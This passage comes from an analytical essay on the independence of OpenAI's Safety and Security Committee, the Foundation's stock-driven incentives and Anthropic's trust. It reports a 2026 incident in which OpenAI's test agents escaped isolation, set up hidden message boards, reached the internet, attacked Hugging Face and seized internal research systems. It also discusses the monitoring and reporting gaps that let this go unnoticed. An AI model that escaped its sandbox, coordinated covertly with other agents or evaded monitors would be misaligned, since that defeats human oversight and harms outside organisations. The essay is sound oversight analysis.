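The SSC looks considerably more independent than the full board. If its members are Kolter, Christiano, Nakasone, Seligman and D'Angelo, only D'Angelo has a listed business tie. The last three are dual directors, but Kolter and Christiano need only one of them for a majority. The committee could therefore probably order a halt without the vote of anyone who does business with OpenAI. It would need the full board only if the company disobeyed.

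### The second director outside the company

When the restructuring took effect in October 2025, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to provide a second. The Delaware Department of Justice said it wanted at least two such directors, including the SSC's chair. Under California's text, at least one current nonprofit director besides the chair will serve only on the nonprofit's board.

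OpenAI had said that one of the Foundation's directors would leave the company's board. Instead, it announced on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, that Christiano would join the Foundation's board and the SSC. The appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's version of the requirement. It satisfies California's only if a "current" director means someone on the board at the deadline, because Christiano was not on the board when OpenAI signed the agreement. OpenAI Report Card, which is very critical of the company, accepts that the appointment met the requirement.

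Bringing in Christiano was probably better than moving a sitting director off the company's board. That director would still have had ties to his old colleagues and would have taken part in the board's earlier decisions. Christiano has also spent his career on the problem the committee exists to handle. But adding him left nine dual directors, and moving one would have reduced the number to eight.

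The OpenAI Foundation said the appointment showed that it wanted "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". OpenAI Report Card calls it the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move, since it came weeks after the news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both may be right about the motive. It matters more that the committee now has a member who shares some of the worries of the company's critics, and that he holds one of the committee's five votes and one of the full board's eleven.

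Christiano's independence is good but imperfect. A board made up almost entirely of the company's directors appointed him, and he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. To avoid a conflict of interest there, he has withdrawn from all model evaluations and everything that concerns OpenAI, so the government has lost some of his help.

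### A charity whose wealth is OpenAI stock

Practically all of the Foundation's own wealth depends on the company. At the end of 2025 it had assets of about $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times on the Foundation's tax filing. A year earlier it had about $14 million on hand. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) breaks the $167 billion down into $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI Group and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares.

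If OpenAI's shares fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose $14 billion on its equity. The rights may be the *warrant* it received in the restructuring, which lets it buy shares later at a set price. If so, they would lose at least another $2.7 billion, because a warrant usually falls by a larger percentage than the shares do. The total loss of about $16.7 billion would be roughly 400 times the $41 million the Foundation gave away in 2025. The loss would be larger today, because investors valued the company much more highly in March 2026.

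The warrant pays out if the share price is more than ten times as high after 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed and could bias the SSC. The concern seems exaggerated for a single launch, because only the price after 15 years counts. A six-week delay to Heron will hardly affect that price, while a disaster that ruined the company would make the warrant worthless. But the warrant does reward large gambles, since it pays the Foundation nothing if the shares rise ninefold and a great deal if they rise thirtyfold.

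Directors cannot keep the Foundation's wealth for themselves, so the stake does not compromise their financial independence. But it can influence even a director who cares only about the mission, which is a more serious problem. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more the nonprofit will have for its philanthropy. A conscientious director could therefore see a profitable launch as a way to fund medical research.

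In the Heron example, launching on time brings the company an expected net gain of $1.5 billion. If the Foundation owns a quarter of the company, its share is $375 million and the other owners gain $1.125 billion. People outside the company bear $4.5 billion in expected harm without compensation. The launch therefore still does humanity more harm than good, unless each dollar the Foundation receives does at least nine dollars' worth of good. A director could plausibly believe that research into curing diseases does that much good, and could vote to launch Heron for that reason alone, without considering investors' interests.

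One reply is that the Foundation already has far more money than it is using. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that by December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. If its assets fell by 10%, it would still have about $150 billion, enough to keep approving grants at that rate for a hundred years. An extra $375 million from Heron would probably sit in the Foundation's accounts for decades before it helped any patient.

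The SSC's members also owe their duty to the mission, not to the value of the Foundation's assets. A spokesperson for the Foundation said that the holdings exist to support the mission. The mission-only rule forbids the company's directors to consider the financial interests of stockholders. The Foundation is a stockholder, so on a literal reading the directors must ignore its $167 billion when they decide on Heron.

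This is a good answer in law, but it is hard to enforce against a director who sincerely thinks the money serves the mission. Not For Private Gain suggests that the attorneys general should require the committee to record its reasons whenever it makes an important decision. The record would not reveal every motive, but a member would find it awkward to write down that Heron should go ahead because the Foundation needs the money.

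The Foundation could also sell its stock and invest in something else. It would keep its power over the company's board, because that power comes from the Class N shares, not its ordinary equity. But selling would make the directors less independent of investors, because holders of two-thirds of the company's shares can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its original 26% against a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares. If it had sold all its stock, two-thirds would be enough. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, but investors could remove directors they considered too cautious.

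The Foundation's members do not profit personally, but as long as the Foundation holds nearly everything in OpenAI stock, its finances suffer whenever its committee stops a profitable model. Gradually selling part of the stake would be a reasonable compromise.

### Anthropic's trustees and the people around them

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's Class T share in Anthropic carries no economic rights, so the trust loses no money if the company's share price falls. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic's prospectus describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". The trustees choose their own successors, although Anthropic's board picked the first five. None of them appears to sit on the company's board. The trustees are more independent than the OpenAI Foundation's directors in their finances, their selection and their separation from the company's board.

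The people who would have to stop Heron are less independent than the trustees, who can stop a launch only through the directors they elect and remove. Listed companies commonly pay directors partly in stock, so even directors the Trust chose may lose money if the company delays a model. The founders fill three other seats and also run the company. Employees would have to carry out the order, and they might resist it. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit after the board fired the chief executive, and he was reinstated within days.

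The five trustees have no financial stake in the company, while its founders and employees have hundreds of billions of dollars in it. At the $83 offer price, the shares that Financial Express lists for the seven founders are worth about $141 billion. NPR puts the employees' stake at $232 billion. If that figure does not include the founders, the two groups together have more than $370 billion in the company.

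How much this matters depends on how the stock market reacts. In the Heron example, the delay costs a $1 trillion company about 0.15% of its value. An employee with the average $44 million in equity would lose $66,000, and few people that rich would defy their board over that amount. But if investors took the delay as a sign of deeper trouble and the shares fell by 10%, the same employee would lose $4.4 million. The trustees should expect more resistance to a halt that frightens investors than to one that only postpones sales.

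Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell, told NPR that the new wealth would raise "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" at the company. She may be right, but wealth can also make people braver, since an engineer with $44 million does not need his salary and is freer to object to a launch or resign over it. On the day of the listing, Amodei said the company's stronger finances only increased its resolve to do the right thing.

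The pressure should also ease over time. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, so most of their wealth was still in Anthropic stock afterward. As they sell more and diversify, a fall in the share price will hurt them less. The riskiest period for a dispute over Heron is when employees have become rich on paper but have not yet sold, as was the case at OpenAI when its board dismissed Altman.

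### Whether the founders' pledges change the incentive

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity in the company to charity, according to The Straits Times. A founder with $20 billion in equity would keep $4 billion. If a delay to Heron cut the share price by 10%, the founder would lose $400 million and the charities would lose $1.6 billion.

The pledge reduces the incentive to launch by four-fifths for a founder who cares mostly about his own wealth, and few executives have promised anything similar. It also makes a purely selfish motive less plausible, since someone content with $4 billion would presumably accept $3.6 billion.

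But a founder who sincerely made the pledge still cares what happens to the other 80%. If he values a dollar for his chosen charity as much as a dollar for himself, the pledge does not weaken his incentive. He may even find it easier to justify a risky launch, because he can tell himself the money is for malaria or cancer research. The OpenAI Foundation's directors face the same temptation, although they did not earn the money and cannot keep any of it.

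The pledge would do more to make the founders independent of the company's money if they gave the stock away soon, to charities that sold it and invested elsewhere, because the share price would then no longer affect how much good the gift could do. However, a founder who sells too many shares can lose their place in Founder LLC and their vote on three of Anthropic's directors. If the rule also covers gifts, a founder who wants to keep their influence over the company has a reason to delay the gift.

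## What the bodies know, and harm that happens before release

Even an independent body can stop only what it learns about in time, and a power over releases does not cover harm that a model does while the company is still training it, testing it or using it internally. A good case for checking both points came in July 2026, when OpenAI's own models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

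### Harm before launch

Heron's timeline started on day 0, when training ended, but a model can do damage before then. During training, developers give it many tasks, often let it run code, and reward it when it succeeds. During testing, they may switch off its safeguards to find out the worst it can do. In *internal deployment*, employees use the model for their own work, before or without any release. If OpenAI's staff started using Heron on day 5 and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviewed it on day 35, Heron would have been writing software for the company for a month before the review.

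Internal deployment matters more as models get better at AI research. NPR reports that in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found Anthropic's capabilities improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because its researchers were using AI tools. Christiano, the SSC's newest member, sees a meaningful risk that such acceleration will lead to an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This loss of control could happen entirely inside one company, and a power to halt releases would not prevent it.

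The committee could use a release as leverage, though. It might refuse to clear Heron until OpenAI repaired its test environment, and managers who wanted to launch would probably make the repairs. This works when the committee knows about the fault and a launch is coming up. But the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the committee would have had to hold up some other product over it.

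Some choices during development also limit what anyone can find out later. Monitoring software scans the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, its *chain of thought*, for signs of misconduct. In a letter to Sam Altman, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) noted that OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra at its launch as "less monitorable". A committee that first considers monitorability at the final review has to accept the design or throw away months of work.

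### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates in the table. The June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the date tests resumed comes from Not For Private Gain. The *agents* were copies of OpenAI's models working on separate tasks. They were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another.

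| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents in a shared internal service | Apparently nothing |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | An internal team saw internet access and messages in late May |
| 27 June | Used the message board to move through the network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test could go on |
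| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff opened an incident and removed exposed passwords, then rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and got back online | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nothing |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert started an investigation, and staff connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack |

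Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly admitted its part on the 21st. Around 700 agents took part, running code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloading four private code repositories. OpenAI says that none of its own customers' data was involved, and the damage seems fairly small for an attack on this scale. But the company had about six weeks after the first sighting, and two weeks after the June alert, before the attack happened.

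OpenAI lost that time mostly because different people knew different parts of what had happened. One team had seen the messages in May. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not realise that a message board existed, so they fixed an insecure server and let the tests resume. Each decision is easy to understand on its own. OpenAI has accepted some blame. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. In the summary it published the same day, it wrote "should" instead of "could".

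OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors that might have caught the agents, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An engineer could easily stop a test in a day, but a committee of part-time directors would have very little time to arrange a meeting.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks and learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face. OpenAI says an internal alert came first, and Avcioglu's (2026) *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* likewise reports that the company informed Hugging Face on 20 July. No court has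 ruled on any of this. In both versions, OpenAI's managers understood what had happened about a week after the attack ended, so nobody who relied on them for information could have known sooner.

### What the committee was told

The public record contains about one sentence on the SSC's role. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", and Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a spokesperson repeating this three days later. The committee therefore presumably knew about the attack by the day the public did. OpenAI's long account of 26 August does not mention the committee or the board.

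Nobody has said whether the committee had heard about the May sightings, the June alert or the July outage. Blumenthal asked Altman when the committee was informed, what part it had played in the investigation, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. He requested answers by 24 September, and neither he nor OpenAI appears to have published any.

The committee probably did not know. If the leaders who handled the outage were unaware of the message board, it is hard to see who would have told Zico Kolter, the committee's chair. Managers knew about the launch of ChatGPT in advance and did not tell the board, but in the weeks before the attack, managers themselves did not understand what was going on. Kolter's right to attend the company's board meetings would not have helped, because nobody could have put the problem on the agenda.

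It is also unclear what the committee did after 21 July. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Blumenthal cites a New York Times report that OpenAI set the terms of that study and gave the two organisations data covering only one week. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left on an abandoned German website over several weeks.

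A narrow study may have been the only way to publish anything by late August. But one week of data could not cover both the July attack and the signs that staff had missed in May and June. A committee overseeing the review had good reason to ask for more. Perhaps it did, and OpenAI has a fuller internal investigation that outsiders have not seen.

California's lawsuit may eventually fill this gap, as Elon Musk's lawsuit did for the events of 2023. The state is suing the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company, so its lawyers can ask what the nonprofit knew. The state is relying on consumer protection and public nuisance law, not on the restructuring agreements, and does not need to prove that the committee failed. It complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*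 quotes no reply to the suit, but an OpenAI spokesperson said in October that the company would give the state information about the incident and had notified the organisations affected.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, in three incidents. According to Not For Private Gain, an outside supplier's configuration error had left the models in an environment that was not sealed off. OpenAI's case was considerably worse because its agents had to break out, and hundreds of them worked together.

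Anthropic's case, however, is a similar test of what an outside body knows. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had discovered the evidence after OpenAI's disclosure. If managers found out only then, the briefings the Long-Term Benefit Trust had recently gained could not have warned the trustees earlier. It is not public when the trustees or Anthropic's directors heard about the incidents, or whether the trustees asked for changes. In any case, the trustees could have stopped a test only through the directors.

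Meta, which has no insulated body over its models, disclosed a similar break-in around the same time. So three companies with very different structures failed to notice in time what their models were doing. Insulated bodies did not cause this, but they do not seem to have helped, because they depend on what managers know and the managers knew too little.

### Part-time members and no visible staff

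The members of the SSC are part-time directors, and most of them have demanding jobs elsewhere. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. The hires it has announced work on grants and general operations, and by September it still had no chief executive. The OpenAI Foundation's home page in October presented its work as three programmes, on life sciences, AI resilience and civil society. Bret Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" in court, which is consistent with what outsiders can see of it.

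The committee may have help that outsiders cannot see. The agreement with California requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, under a contract that OpenAI has not published. People on loan from the company would have the advantage of knowing its systems well, but they would be reporting on colleagues they expect to rejoin.

The amount of material is a problem even for diligent members. California says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. Many may be trivial, but if each took two hours to read and discuss, a member would spend four working weeks on them before looking at a new model. A few investigators could read everything and bring the worst cases to the committee. Five investigators at $1 million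 a year each would cost 0.5% of the $1 billion in grants that the Foundation approved in eight months.

The committee has no staff of its own, so it needs employees who are willing to speak up. OpenAI may have discouraged them when it dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face study, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI says all three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The company did not link this to METR or the incident. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR.

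Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC and two other oversight groups. They denied leaking to the press or working outside their mandates, and wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals, because OpenAI has not given specific reasons. It may have had good ones. A company that has just suffered a security failure needs strict rules about information, and one of the three did open an executive's email, though she says it was an accident. But employees who don't know why the three were dismissed may well decide not to pass on a worry. In an earlier case, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose account appears in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, says he received an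 official warning for sharing a security memo with the board. All four are former employees with a grievance, so their accounts need some caution. Even so, the committee would do well to ensure that anyone at the company can write to it directly without fear.

By then OpenAI had also dissolved its Preparedness team. The case for this, as given in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, is that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, while analysts who sit with the engineers see problems sooner. That may be better for the engineers, but the committee can no longer turn to one team whose job is to know about all the serious risks.

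### Who ordered the training pauses

In August, OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. In September, the company paused evaluation of its most capable models as well as training.

Managers almost certainly ordered both pauses. OpenAI said "we implemented" the August pause. According to The Free Press Journal, the company published an essay in late November, credited to Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI itself, that gave the September pause as an example of a costly decision made without knowing whether competitors would do the same. In its public explanations, OpenAI does not credit the committee with either pause. The committee could have pressed for them in private, but the company would have had little reason to hide this from the attorneys general.

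The committee probably could have ordered them itself, since it oversees development as well as deployment, and training a model is development in the ordinary sense. Its approval right should also cover restarting a test after a security failure, which is surely an action on safety and security. However, the agreement with California refers to overseeing "processes and practices", which fits general rules better than decisions about individual training runs.

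Both readings would let the committee set a rule about restarts. Stopping a run is the cautious choice, and engineers have to make it quickly. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, a deadline no committee could meet. Restarting can usually wait a day or two, and it is also the decision under the most commercial pressure. The worst mistake in July was restarting the tests before anyone understood why the service had failed.

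OpenAI promised in August to make clearer "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", but did not mention the SSC. In November it went slightly further, requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to outside users. It wrote that these decisions "may be" reviewed with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. The committee's oversight could therefore extend to internal deployment. But the wording leaves open who chooses which decisions the committee sees. If managers choose, it could miss those whose importance they have misjudged.

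### Outside evaluators and auditors

The remedy that has gone furthest is to put independent evaluators inside the company. Dario Amodei proposed this in his September essay and committed Anthropic to it, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Apollo Research will study whether a model could secretly work against its developers.

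All of this concerns training, testing and internal use, which a power over releases does not cover. The evaluators also have time to explore, since Apollo is sending six people for four months. It will publish two reports.

Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access, but they have much less. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that nobody has access to the company's internal messages and that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having any serious conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such programmes, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen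 the relationships. Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose good partners but that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

These limits matter because of how OpenAI missed the warnings in May. Only ordinary members of one team knew about the message board. An evaluator who received only the data both sides had agreed on beforehand would not have known what to ask for, but one who chatted with the team over lunch or read its messages could have learned about the board and asked why nobody had stopped the agents.

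The announced terms also do not appear to give the SSC any special role. Apollo will publish its findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI could let the committee read every report in full, since its members are directors who already handle the company's secrets. This would take almost no effort and give the committee the expert help it seems to lack.

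METR's November assessment was uncomfortable for the industry. It is unclear whether the assessment counts as part of Anthropic's evaluation programme, or whether the trustees had any say in it.

The second outside check comes from the accord that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed at the White House on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The board committee adds little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have one each. It could do harm at OpenAI if the company met the commitment by creating a new committee of its own board, whose directors owe duties to stockholders, and sent safety questions there instead of to the SSC.

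An auditor could be more useful, because auditors are good at finding out whether a control that exists on paper is switched on, and OpenAI's monitors were off for these tests. Anyone with lists of the company's tests and monitors could have spotted that in June. OpenAI presents its embedded evaluators as support for its commitments under the accord, so it may not plan to appoint a separate auditor. Four research groups with narrow subjects would not replace an auditor who checks everything.

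### Mandatory reports to the committee

A rule that managers must report incidents to the committee sounds simple, but its value depends on what triggers a report. Suppose OpenAI had been obliged in 2026 to tell the SSC within three days:

| What triggers a report | When the committee hears | Compared with the start of the attack on 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see an agent on the internet without permission | About 29 May | Six weeks before |
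| Staff trace a security alert to agents | 30 June | 11 days before |
| Security staff open an incident | 8 July | Three days before |
| Staff confirm an attack on an outside organisation | 23 July | 12 days after |

Companies will prefer to report only serious, confirmed cases, but under such a rule the committee would have learned about Hugging Face from the news. An early trigger brings far more reports, most of them about minor events. The committee might also have dismissed a report in May about one agent on the internet, as others did. But by 8 July it would have had three reports, showing that agents had escaped in May and shared a message board in June, and that OpenAI had just resumed the same tests on the same service. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have connected these facts at the time.

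OpenAI has adopted a rule like this for the public but apparently not for the committee. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Reuters adds that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them. A committee that learns of incidents from the public notice will usually be too late to stop anything. In November OpenAI also introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to its *Safety* newsroom. OpenAI could easily share a log from such a tool with the committee.

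OpenAI's agreement with California also requires it to report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. OpenAI had not published a first report by early September 2026, and it is unclear whether it has since. The restructuring took effect in late October 2025, so the report was due by late October 2026 if the year runs from that date. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the report to explain how the committee learned of the summer's incidents, what the committee did about them, and what staff and money it has. The agreement does not clearly require any of this, and OpenAI could write about grants and medical research instead.
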